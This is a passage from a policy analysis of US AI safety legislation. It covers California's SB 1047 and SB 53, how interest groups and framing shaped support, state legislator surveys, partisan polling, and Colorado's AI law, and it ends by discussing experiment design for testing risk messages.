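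The mistake about OpenAI affects the paper's argument. Chun and colleagues conclude that large corporations were roughly split, which fits their table if OpenAI is a supporter, because the four frontier developers then divide evenly. When OpenAI is counted as a critic, three of the four were critics and the fourth was a hesitant supporter.

Letters can be unreliable about what a bill says. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024) warned legislators that SB 1047 would make developers liable for any harm from models that other people had built on theirs, and compared this to making an engine designer guarantee every future car. Anthropic read the same provisions as making developers share responsibility for foreseeable harm, with their liability depending on the quality of their safety plans. The alert itself mentions further down that the bill required "reasonable care", which is much less than a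 guarantee. The framework would explain the difference by the filtering of information, though lobbyists also exaggerate on purpose.

### Where interest predicts the sides

Most of the opposition to SB 1047 came from business, as an analyst who looked only at costs would expect. The June 2024 register lists 19 organisations against the bill and two more that would oppose it unless legislators amended it. But the opponents included fuel retailers, land title companies and an association of firms that supply road barriers, none of which was likely to spend $100 million training a model. They may have feared higher software prices or a precedent for liability, since a group that campaigns against lawsuits was also on the list. Or they may simply have signed a letter that CalChamber sent to its usual allies.

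Self-interest explains the developers' positions less well. Anthropic and OpenAI were both San Francisco companies that sold similar products and would have had to comply with the bill, but they took different positions. Elon Musk, who owned another frontier developer, supported the bill. A company that already took expensive precautions might have gained from a law that made its rivals take them too. That could explain Anthropic's position, but not OpenAI's opposition, because OpenAI had a similar safety policy.

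Democrats were divided too. Wiener and Pelosi took opposite positions even though both represented San Francisco, so the local industry cannot account for their disagreement. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged on 19 August that amendments had made the bill clearer and more flexible, but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct". The amendments did not remove this objection to the bill's approach.

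Chun and colleagues list the academics Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell as supporters of SB 1047, and Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li as opponents. Some academics had industry ties; LeCun, for example, worked for Meta. But CalChamber (2024) also publicised a letter against the bill from researchers at seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford. Both bills promised a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which would have given such researchers the computing power they lacked. Many of them evidently feared the rest of SB 1047 more than they valued the cluster, perhaps because they depended on models that companies released openly.

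Of the bill's supporters, actors had the least obvious stake. Chun and colleagues count actors and their unions among them, citing a Verge report that SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union, urged Newsom to sign. SB 1047 concerned weapons, cyberattacks and mass casualties, and would not have stopped a studio from copying an actor's face. An analyst using the Advocacy Coalition Framework would look for a shared policy belief, such as that government should restrain AI companies before they do damage. The union may equally have wanted allies for its own bills. A request in its letter for help with digital copies would favour the second explanation.

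### What changed between the bills

In his veto message on SB 1047 (Office of the Governor, 2024), Newsom noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He objected that the bill covered only large and expensive models and could give the public a "false sense of security" (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). He rejected the idea that states had no role and said a California-only law might well be justified. He then asked a group of experts to recommend an approach. One of the group's three leaders, Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047. SB 53 drew on the group's June 2025 report.

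The comparison below gives SB 1047 as the legislature passed it and SB 53 as amended in September 2025.

| Duty | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10²⁶ operations; the heavier duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Precautions | Safeguards, ability to shut the model down, no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
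| Outside audits | Yearly | None |
| Liability | For harm or imminent danger, penalties of up to 10% of the model's computing cost, 30% for repeat offences, and damages | Up to $1 million for breaking a disclosure or reporting duty or the company's own framework |
| Disclosure | Redacted safety records | The framework, a report on each new model, and confidential summaries of risks from internal use |
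| Accident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees | Protection for employees who deal with critical safety risks, but not for contractors |
| Cloud companies | Must check large customers | No duty |

For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the first penalty under SB 1047 could have reached $100 million. The penalty for a violation of SB 53 is at most $1 million, a hundredth as much. The two penalties apply to different acts, so the ratio is only a rough measure, but a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 18 hours.

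SB 53 did not address Newsom's complaint about size. It kept the same computing threshold and excused companies with lower revenue from most of the duties, so it focused even more on the largest developers. His complaint applied less strongly to SB 53, because a duty to publish a plan is lighter than the "stringent standards" he had objected to. Still, a drafter who followed his veto message would have extended the bill to small models used in risky settings, and Wiener got Newsom's signature without doing so.

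### Which change moved which group

Anthropic's shift is the easiest to trace. In 2024 it asked for amendments before it would support SB 1047. Legislators then dropped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred. Anthropic cited both changes when it explained why it now viewed the bill more favourably. It still objected to audits, checks on cloud customers, short deadlines for reporting accidents, and whistleblower protections that it thought people could abuse. SB 53 removed or softened all of these. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last big round of amendments.

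Anthropic also gave up SB 1047's liability rules. Its 2024 letter had called them one of the bill's main benefits and warned that under disclosure alone, companies would face only public disapproval. SB 53 has no comparable liability. Anthropic's letter in support said the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many of its rivals already followed. The new bill therefore required little change from Anthropic, although a legal duty prevents a company from quietly abandoning those practices later.

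CalChamber's change was smaller. In 2024 it said that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair SB 1047. A year later, writing with two technology associations about SB 53, it thanked Wiener for his amendments, including one that reduced the detail companies had to publish. It also asked for more changes, such as a 60-day period in which companies could correct violations without penalty. It complained that the bill left out small developers of powerful models, citing China's DeepSeek, and quoted the governor's experts, who had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. Business lobbies rarely ask for a law to cover more businesses, and covering small developers would have given CalChamber more allies against the bill. But it may have been sincere, since it had made a similar point in 2024.

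Timing is the best evidence for the remaining groups. When SB 53 contained only whistleblower protections and CalCompute, the Senate Judiciary Committee received no timely opposition, and the Senate passed it 37–0 in May 2025. Wiener then added the disclosure duties. By July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was recording opposition from the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress. In September legislators deleted the audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped contractors from the whistleblower rules. The new duties had created opponents, and these two groups remained opposed after the bill was weakened.

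The opposition had shrunk, though, from 21 organisations on SB 1047 to nine. The fuel retailers, title companies and barrier firms were gone, which fits the idea that they had opposed SB 1047 because of liability. Support had widened to include parents' groups, the state labour federation and the University of California, where the bill would place CalCompute if possible. The register lists 56 supporters, but three entries are for Encode, a youth group that sponsored the bill, under different versions of its name. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, is not listed. It may have thought the new bill too weak or been busy with other work.

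Asking for an amendment can also backfire. An early draft of SB 1047 exempted developers who could show in advance that a model would be harmless. CalChamber complained that nobody could show this without first training the model, which the draft did not allow. The committee agreed that the exemption made little sense and removed it, so every developer above the threshold would have had to meet the full duties.

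### Ways of settling the conflict

An exemption frees some of the people a rule would otherwise bind. It works when those people are the ones resisting the rule and their conduct adds little to the danger. SB 53's revenue threshold spares small developers most of the paperwork, but if a small company can train a dangerous model cheaply, the exemption also removes some of the protection. It does nothing for the large companies, which have the most money for lobbying.

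Phasing in a requirement gives people time to prepare but also gives opponents time to organise. The audits in SB 53 were not due to begin until 2030, and legislators removed them before the bill passed. A delay is safer when the law already commits money or staff to the later stage, because someone then has a reason to defend that stage.

A weaker rule can win over companies that would fight a strict one. In the earlier worked example, at a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, a strict rule that halved the risk was worth 10 to each group but cost the developer 20 and the public 1. Suppose a disclosure rule removes only a tenth of the risk and costs the developer 1 and the public 0.1. It is worth 2 to each group, so both prefer it to no rule. But the public's net gain is only 1.9, compared with 9 under the strict rule. The groups can therefore sincerely agree on disclosure and still disagree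 about anything stricter.

Compensating the losers could make the strict rule acceptable to both sides at a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe, but not at 2 per cent, because the developer would then lose 10 overall and the public would gain only 9. CalCompute is a kind of compensation for researchers and start-ups, though SB 53 sets it up only if legislators later fund it.

Proposals in 2026 for a public stake in AI companies would compensate people by giving them part of the profits from a technology that might harm them or take their jobs. Semafor reported that the AFL-CIO was sceptical of a government stake. A union has some reason to be, because the payments could be small. If AI companies paid out $500 billion a year and the public owned a tenth of them, 250 million adults would each receive $200 a year, which would be little comfort to someone who had lost a $50,000 job. If the government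 bought its shares at the market price, it would be making an investment, and the public would be compensated only if the shares did well.

A public stake in the developer would also change who wants regulation. If the public owned half of the developer in the example, it would bear half of the developer's cost of 20. The strict rule would then cost the public 11 instead of 1, and the other shareholders 10 instead of 20. The public would want the rule only if the chance of catastrophe exceeded 2.2 per cent, up from 0.2, and the other owners would want it above 2 per cent, down from 4. Their interests would almost coincide, mostly because the public had become as reluctant to regulate as the company's owners. With a 10 per cent stake, the thresholds would be 0.6 and 3.6 per cent, so most of the conflict would remain. People who fear job losses might reasonably accept such a trade, but those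 who mainly want strict safety rules have reason to be wary of it.

### Signs of a false settlement

A veto rarely settles the dispute over a bill. CalChamber (2024) thanked Newsom for rejecting SB 1047 and in the same statement looked ahead to new standards in 2025. A signature can leave the dispute just as unsettled, and the clearest sign is that the losers pursue it in another venue. OpenAI had asked for federal regulation in its 2024 letter. Leading the Future began its campaign against state laws in August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the Assembly. Even Anthropic later drafted a federal bill that would override some state laws.

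Duties dropped in a compromise are also worth tracking, because they can return in later bills. Wiener's second bill lost its audit requirement and never included SB 1047's liability for harm. In 2026 the federal FRONTIER Act brought back independent assessment, and the SAFE AI draft brought back liability. The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act that the legislature passed in 2025 set a 72-hour deadline for reporting accidents and fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences. The industry's investors then spent millions of dollars against Alex Bores, one of the act's sponsors.

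When legislators redraft a bill quickly, apparent agreement is less reliable because a group's recorded position may describe its view of an earlier draft. Legislators changed SB 53 so much on the Assembly floor that it had to go back to committee on 11 September 2025, where each side could call two witnesses for two minutes each, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The Assembly passed the bill the next day by 45 votes to 7 (California Legislature, 2025).

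SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend every year whether to change the definitions that decide which developers the law covers, which is one of the law's hardest questions. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. Business groups that respond by arguing over where the threshold should be have probably accepted the duty to publish, while those that ask the legislature to repeal the duty or Congress to override it have not.

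## Tracing how a frame changes the sides

Wiener won over some opponents of SB 1047 by changing what his bill required. A sponsor can also gain or lose supporters by describing the danger differently, sometimes without changing the bill at all. The same rule on testing AI models might interest police chiefs if its sponsor talks about fraud, and parents' groups if the sponsor talks about chatbots that harm children.

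### Five questions about a frame

An analyst can trace these changes by asking the same questions about every frame. Who is the victim? Who is to blame? What is the remedy? Who would pay for it? Which existing dispute does the frame connect to AI? Campaigners usually answer the first three but seldom mention who would pay, so the analyst has to work that out from the remedy. The last question matters because many people who have never thought about AI regulation already hold views on policing, race or big business, and a frame can lead them to apply those views to AI.

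The answers below are for the United States. They are starting points, to check against what groups actually do.

| Frame | Victim | Who is to blame | Remedy | Who pays | Existing quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Everyone | Frontier developers racing one another | Testing, approval before release, limits on capability | Frontier developers; users who wait for new models | Government regulation against free enterprise |
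| Misuse by criminals | People whom criminals hack, defraud or attack | Criminals, and developers whose models help them | Restricted access, policing, safeguards in models | Open-weight developers; honest users who face checks | Crime and national security; open against closed software |
| Job loss | Workers | Employers and developers | Limits on automation, retraining, taxes on AI companies | Employers, AI companies or taxpayers | Labour against business |
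| Harm to children | Children and their parents | Chatbot companies | Age checks, safer design | Chatbot companies; adults who must prove their age | Children's use of social media; free speech and privacy |
| Racial bias | Minority job applicants, customers and suspects | Developers, and the employers, insurers and police who use their software | Tests for bias, reporting by race | The same developers and users | Civil rights, policing and diversity programmes |
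| Concentrated corporate power | Customers, small rivals and voters | The largest AI companies and their investors | Antitrust action, limits on lobbying, public ownership | Those companies' shareholders | Big business, and which party its owners support |
| Data-centre costs | Neighbours and people who pay electricity bills | Data-centre developers, utilities and councils | Refusing permits, charging developers the full cost of power | Developers; building workers; towns that lose tax revenue | Land use, the environment and energy prices |

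A group can be to blame in one frame and a victim in another. Suppose a bill would ban developers from releasing downloadable models that could help a terrorist. If its sponsor talks about misuse, open-weight developers are part of the danger, and the ban doesn't affect companies that keep their models private. Opponents can respond with the corporate-power frame, in which the ban lets a few large companies control the market, and open-weight developers and their customers are the victims. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* records both arguments. Someone who worries about both terrorism and monopolies could support either side, though only an experiment can measure how many people would change their position if the frame changed.

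### The survey of state legislators

The last column of the table is the hardest to fill in, because a frame might be part of several conflicts or none. The best evidence on which frames divide politicians comes from *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026). The paper examines why American states passed AI laws with votes from both parties between 2019 and 2022, and what might end that cooperation.

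They identified four partisan triggers, or features of a proposal that divide legislators by party. The first is how the problem is defined, and the second is the policy tool, such as a ban or a duty to notify people. The third is the participants, since legislators may react to who testifies as much as to what they say. The fourth is the policy subsystem that handles the bill, meaning the established circle of officials, lobbyists and experts who deal with a subject such as insurance or criminal justice, along with their usual disagreements.

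In December 2021, the researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states completed the survey. The parties mostly agreed on the general problem. Some 96 per cent of respondents wanted careful management of AI, and 65 per cent thought it better to start regulating immediately than to wait. Asked to choose between two statements, 76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans chose the one describing AI's social and ethical risks as a major concern.

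They disagreed more about policy tools. Formal government regulation appealed to 67 per cent of Democrats and 38 per cent of Republicans, while most Republicans preferred government to monitor companies and offer incentives. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to want more AI expertise in government. When legislators ranked whom to listen to, Republicans placed private companies much higher than Democrats did, but on ethical questions both parties ranked academics second on average.

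The survey's widest gaps between the parties were on questions about particular uses of AI. Some 51 per cent of Democrats but only 18 per cent of Republicans thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits. For autonomous weapons, the figures were 65 and 29 per cent. The parties hardly differed over self-driving cars (28 and 31 per cent) or personalised recommendations (53 and 48 per cent).

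The wording of the question on predictive policing may have widened the gap. It included complaints that the software increases arrests in minority neighbourhoods, which reminded legislators of the existing quarrel over race and policing before they answered. The question about self-driving cars covered only malfunctions and hacking. Jacobson and colleagues also cite a survey of the public in which Democrats were, surprisingly, the party more willing to support predictive policing.

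AI can belong to many subsystems, so a bill's sponsors have some choice over which one it falls under. Jacobson and colleagues call the search for the most favourable one "subsystem shopping". In venue shopping, which is better known, campaigners choose between institutions such as a court and a legislature. A sponsor who shops for a subsystem may stay in the same legislature but present a facial-recognition bill as being about schools and privacy instead of crime.

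### Idaho, Illinois and Colorado

In 2019, Idaho's legislature considered a bill on software that helps judges decide which defendants can go free before trial. Supporters said such software could be racially biased, and the bill required proof that it was free of bias. One representative denied that this was a problem. A spokesman for the state's criminal defence lawyers said the bill addressed a theoretical bias while obstructing reform of cash bail, which he said was already unfair.

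The bill's Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then changed the argument, saying that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave to each factor and that "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box". The bill narrowly got through committee, and legislators removed the requirement to prove the absence of bias. The bill still required the software's documents to be open to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets. The Republican-dominated legislature passed it unanimously.

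The bail industry pushed for the bill, and Jeff Clayton, the head of the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail, played a central part in drafting and amending it. Those companies lose customers if judges rely on software to release more people without bail, so Republicans who usually listen to business heard an established industry asking for regulation. A civil-liberties group also helped. Its witness described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of an algorithm in decisions about Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, and this interested some legislators who had opposed the bill. The debate had become one about government's use of technology, an issue on which the parties were not already divided.

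Illinois went the other way. In 2019, it required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess their video interviews. The bill had support from both parties, and the Chamber of Commerce registered in favour. Two years later, legislators considered an amendment that would make employers report the race and ethnicity of applicants, interviewees and hires if they relied on AI alone to decide who got an in-person interview. The amendment set no penalty for failing to report, and Representative Wheeler, a Republican, defended it as "dipping our toe in the water", but a small bloc of Republicans in each chamber voted against it.

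Groups in Colorado divided more sharply in 2021 over a bill requiring insurers to test their algorithms for discrimination and report the results. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for drastic changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups spoke in favour, and no academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote.

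A year later, the same state paused new purchases of facial-recognition systems by police and public schools and set interim rules for their use. Some Republicans who had spoken against the insurance bill voted for this one, although it was stricter. Six academics supported it. The only witnesses against it came from the Security Industry Association and Clearview AI, a young company with little lobbying experience. Even the police chiefs' association favoured a pause. Jacobson and colleagues think that including schools also kept the debate from turning into the usual party argument about crime.

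### How far the cases can be trusted

These cases fit the idea that talk of race divides legislators and talk of transparency unites them, but other explanations fit too. When Chaney stopped talking about bias, Idaho also dropped a duty that software makers might have been unable to meet. Illinois added references to race and paperwork requirements in the same amendment. The two Colorado bills differed in subject, witnesses and tools, and one restrained private companies while the other restrained public bodies. To isolate the effect of the frame, a researcher would need a case in which a sponsor changed the argument for a bill without changing its text.

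Only about 2 per cent of the legislators replied to the survey, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. Republicans made up 65 per cent of the sample, compared with 54 per cent of all state legislators. The sample included only about 43 Democrats, so chance alone could produce a gap of up to roughly 18 points between the parties on a yes-or-no question. The lack of a significant difference on when to start regulating is therefore weak evidence that the parties agreed.

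The study also covers only bills that became law, so it would miss any bill that failed because its frame divided the parties. All the data come from 2019 to 2022, before most legislators had used a chatbot or met a lobbyist for a frontier developer.

Jacobson and colleagues warn that some of the agreement they found may be "pseudo-consensus", in which both parties vote for a measure while hoping for opposite results. Democrats may accept a mild duty to notify people because they expect to strengthen it later. Republicans may accept the same duty because it imposes little burden and gives the state's tacit approval to the use of AI, which could help prevent stricter rules. California's 37–0 Senate vote for an early version of SB 53, before Wiener added the disclosure duties, may have been another case.

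They expected cooperation to become harder as developers learned to lobby and disrupted industries adapted or disappeared. Developers and their investors did organise, but they financed rival campaign networks, both of which supported candidates from both parties. That has probably delayed a simple contest between a pro-AI party and an anti-AI one.

### Whether AI has become a party issue

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats were. In 2021, 45 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 31 per cent of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). The Republican share peaked at 59 per cent in 2023. The parties were level in 2025, and by June 2026 the share was 56 per cent among Democrats and 49 per cent among Republicans.

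The new gap of 7 points is half the size of the one in 2021, but the reversal was large. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 45 to 63 per cent among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties hardly changed. President Trump's enthusiasm for AI may have reassured his supporters and alarmed his opponents, although Republican concern had begun to fall before he returned to office.

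Republicans and Democrats have also moved apart in their opinions of AI companies. In the 2026 Axios Harris ranking of corporate reputations, OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from 1 point in 2024 (Axios, 2026). The gap for Anthropic, which had refused the Trump administration's demand to lift certain safeguards, was 1 point. John Gerzema, the head of the Harris Poll, described a cultural division over whether AI is a benefactor or a "broligarchy". Because the partisan gap differs between companies, an analyst filling in the row on corporate power should note which company the campaigners name.

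Press releases for surveys about regulation describe less conflict. "The demand for regulation is not a partisan issue," said a researcher in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). In that survey of 1,330 people in February and March, 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans said that government had done too little. Both are majorities, but they are 24 points apart. The centre asked again in the summer, for its *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026).

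Other surveys found much smaller gaps, in some cases for reasons that have little to do with AI. *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, tested detailed proposals, but the program chose them because earlier surveys had found agreement on them. A campaign group, Demand Progress, commissioned the poll in Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025), and the poll in TIME came from the AI Policy Institute, which advocates caution. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues describe their own national survey in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (2025). Fox News (2026) used a Democratic and a Republican polling firm together, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) covers only Georgia.

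| Statement or answer | Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A "careful controlled approach", keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, is better than racing to be first | TIME: 1,040 Americans, June 2024 | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| AI programs that make critical decisions about people should first pass a government test | Program for Public Consultation: national figures, published July 2026 | 82% | 78% | 4 |
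| A new federal agency should monitor and regulate AI | The same | 85% | 79% | 6 |
| Protecting the public should come before promoting innovation | Fox News: 1,002 registered voters, May 2026 | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy | Common Dreams: 2,257 likely voters, published December 2025 | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| AI will threaten the future of humanity | Eichen and colleagues: national sample, April 2025 | 60% | 53% | 7 |
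| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | Pew Research Center: US adults, 2026 | 75% | 68% | 7 |
| AI will be bad for children's safety online | Annenberg Public Policy Center: 1,320 adults, June–July 2026 | 66% | 57% | 9 |
| Government should strictly regulate AI | Eichen and colleagues: as above | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| Opposed to new data centres in their area | Annenberg Public Policy Center: as above | 69% | 54% | 15 |
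| AI will be bad for employment | The same | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| Government should do more to regulate AI, rather than leave companies to regulate themselves | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution: 1,000 likely voters in Georgia, October 2026 | 82% | 61% | 21 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center: as above | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Opposed to building more data centres for AI | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution: as above | 79% | 47% | 32 |

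In a poll of 1,000 people with about 400 from each party, chance could account for a gap of up to about 7 points, so the smallest gaps in the table are hard to distinguish from zero or from one another.

Part of the disagreement comes from the wording, because people who answer that government has done "too little" are also judging the administration in power. In the Annenberg survey, 31 per cent of Republicans but only 12 per cent of Democrats said that the government had done about the right amount, while 9 per cent of Republicans and 8 per cent of Democrats said it had done too much. Since few people in either party wanted less regulation, the gap seems to partly reflect opinions of Trump.

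Survey answers about trust support this reading. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* describes a 2025 Pew survey in which 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the US government to regulate AI effectively. For the European Union, the figures were roughly reversed. The University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact* reports that in Pew's 2026 survey, Democrats were again more sceptical than Republicans of the US government's ability to regulate AI. These answers might reverse under a Democratic president even if nobody changed their mind about AI.

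Distrust of Trump is not a complete explanation. The Georgia poll asked what government should do and still found a 21-point gap. Its question contrasted government with companies regulating themselves, which may have reminded people of the older argument over regulating business. A proposal for a particular test gives people less reason to think of that argument.

The claim that party makes no difference also depends on which traits the analysis adjusts for. Eichen and colleagues found that the 12-point gap on strict regulation was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for ideology, income, education and other traits. But conservatives are mostly Republicans and liberals mostly Democrats, so adjusting for ideology removes much of what people mean by a party difference. The adjustment also doesn't change the 12-point gap that a senator would find when counting voters.

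Small changes in wording can also affect answers about extinction. In July 2023, about three in four voters in each party thought AI *could* eventually threaten the existence of the human race, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The April 2025 figures are lower, but they concern whether AI *will* threaten humanity's future, so they are not evidence that people became less afraid. Neither poll found a large party gap.

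Republicans' responses to the survey's wording on bias fit their votes in the state legislatures. The Maryland programme told respondents that a government test would help to ensure that AI systems "do not have unintended biases", and 78 per cent of Republicans approved. The phrase did not mention race, and it appeared alongside privacy and security. Colorado's insurance bill focused on discrimination against protected groups, and no Republican voted for it.

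The partisan gap over data centres narrowed while opposition grew in both parties. Between the two Annenberg surveys, opposition rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, so the gap fell from 18 points to 15. Local costs seem to be turning Republicans against data centres even as their party's leaders promote them.

Neither party clearly owns AI as an issue. Fox News (2026) found in April that 51 per cent of 1,001 registered voters thought Democrats would handle it better, while 46 per cent chose Republicans. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which few people saw an advantage for either party. The two results are compatible because nearly everyone in the Fox poll picked a party, including people who may have seen little difference between them. The AP-NORC poll also found that most people in both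 parties wanted government to keep AI under human control, but about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with only half of Republicans. Republicans cared more about competing with China.

Jobs seem the most likely AI issue to become an ordinary partisan fight. Sophie Borwein and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians for *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*. People who thought AI would replace workers wanted policies to delay or stop job losses, while optimists preferred retraining and other help with adapting. Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that these preferences lined up with party. Borwein and colleagues surveyed people only once, so they cannot say whether the division is growing. Pew has tracked expectations over time, and found that the share of Democrats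 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58 to 75 per cent between 2024 and 2026, while the share of Republicans stayed near 70.

By late 2026, AI safety rules had not become a party issue among voters the way taxes or immigration are. But voters' views of AI companies, jobs and the government's record had begun to divide by party. A sponsor who wants votes from both parties for a testing rule therefore has a reason to avoid those three subjects.

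### When an agreeable frame leaves out the harm

If bias divides legislators and transparency does not, a sponsor who follows that advice can pass a bill by no longer talking about bias, but the bill may do nothing for the people whom a biased system harms.

Colorado's AI law became part of the national dispute over diversity programmes. The law, passed in 2024, required companies to take care that AI did not discriminate in decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. The governor, the attorney general and the bill's own sponsor promised almost at once to revise it because technology companies objected. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department moved to join the suit. The department argued that the law was itself discriminatory, partly because it exempted some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

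In May, the legislature replaced the law by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate (The Colorado Sun, *Colorado's fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the new version on 14 May (CBS News, 2026). Companies must tell people when AI helps make an important decision about them and give them a chance to appeal. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), the new law drops the concept of algorithmic discrimination, along with the duties to avoid and report it. Companies also no longer need a programme to manage the risk, according to the privacy group EPIC in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

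The reactions resemble pseudo-consensus. A trade association for technology companies praised a more workable approach, while a coalition of unions and consumer groups called the law "a good first step". Representative Javier Mabrey, a Democrat, voted for it but said it did "nowhere near enough" to protect people, and he promised to return to the subject.

Suppose an employer's software offers interviews to 20 per cent of white applicants and 10 per cent of equally qualified Black applicants. Each rejected applicant receives a notice and may appeal, but none can see the two rates, so none can tell from their own rejection that the software is biased. The employer could find out by testing the software, but the new law doesn't require it to. The reports that Illinois legislators argued about in 2021 would at least have given the state the numbers it needed to start asking about bias.

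Clayton's answer in Idaho was that academics can look for bias themselves if the software's workings are public, whether or not the legislature agrees that bias exists. Idaho's law makes this possible because companies cannot claim trade secrecy, but someone still needs the time and skill to look. A notice to one job applicant gives researchers much less to work with. Representative Flowers, an Illinois Democrat, worried that such a notice might even give employers cover for using a biased system.

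The case for compromise is stronger when the alternative is no law. Chaney's bill barely got out of committee, so insisting on proof of fairness might have left Idaho with secret software that no one could examine. Mabrey also reasoned that some regulation was better than none. But a sponsor whose party has the votes may not need to compromise. Colorado's Democrats, for example, passed the insurance law on their own.

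It would help to know whether weak laws lead to stronger ones, but Illinois and Colorado are too few examples to settle the question. Illinois first imposed a duty to notify applicants and later added a reporting requirement. Colorado passed the stronger law first, and legislators cut it back before it took effect.

A sponsor can check a new frame by asking what the original victim could do under the redraft that was impossible before. A defendant in Idaho could have an expert examine the software. A job applicant in Colorado could appeal a decision but could not discover a pattern. The same check applies to bills meant to keep AI under human control. Campaigners might present such a bill as child protection, since parents in both parties worry about chatbots. If the bill that passes requires only age checks, it may protect some children, but it will do nothing to stop a model from escaping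 human control.

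## Testing how a message changes concern, action and division

A campaigner who presents a bill on human control of AI as child protection hopes to attract some people without driving others away. An ordinary poll can't test whether this works, because everyone hears the same words. In an experiment, researchers assign people to groups at random, show each group a different message and compare their answers. Since only chance decides who sees which message, a large difference between the groups is probably due to the message.

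An experiment on AI risk messages should measure how worried people are (concern), whether they sign, donate, write or turn up (action), whom they hold responsible (blame), and whether groups move apart (division). Most researchers have measured only concern or people's stated willingness to act. None of the experiments described here reports whom people blamed, although experiments on automation and prejudice have looked at this.

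A message can divide two groups without changing their average support for a rule. Suppose 60 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans favour a testing law. After a message about corporate power, support rises to 70 per cent among Democrats and falls to 50 per cent among Republicans. If the parties are equal in size, average support is still 60 per cent, and a researcher who looks only at the average will conclude that the message had no effect.

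### The number of people an experiment needs

Looking for division takes far more people than looking for an average effect. For a yes-or-no question, the number needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d²

p is the share who would say yes without the message, and d is the smallest effect the researcher wants to detect. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80 per cent power, which means that it would detect a real effect of size d four times out of five.

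If half of people would say yes without seeing the message, each group needs 1,570 people (7.85 × 0.5 ÷ 0.0025) to detect a change of 5 percentage points. With one group that sees the message and one that doesn't, the experiment needs 3,140 people.

Now suppose the researcher wants to know whether the message affects Democrats 5 points more than Republicans. The effect within each party is a difference between two uncertain percentages, so comparing the parties combines the errors of four groups. Each group needs 3,140 people, or about 12,500 in all. Detecting a gap of 2.5 points would require about 50,000 people.

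### Extinction stories and concern about present harms

The ethics researchers who objected to the extinction warnings of 2023 feared that the warnings would distract people from harms AI was already causing. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three preregistered experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

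Some participants read five headlines about AI catastrophes, each with a short opening text. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the sets would differ in content more than in tone.

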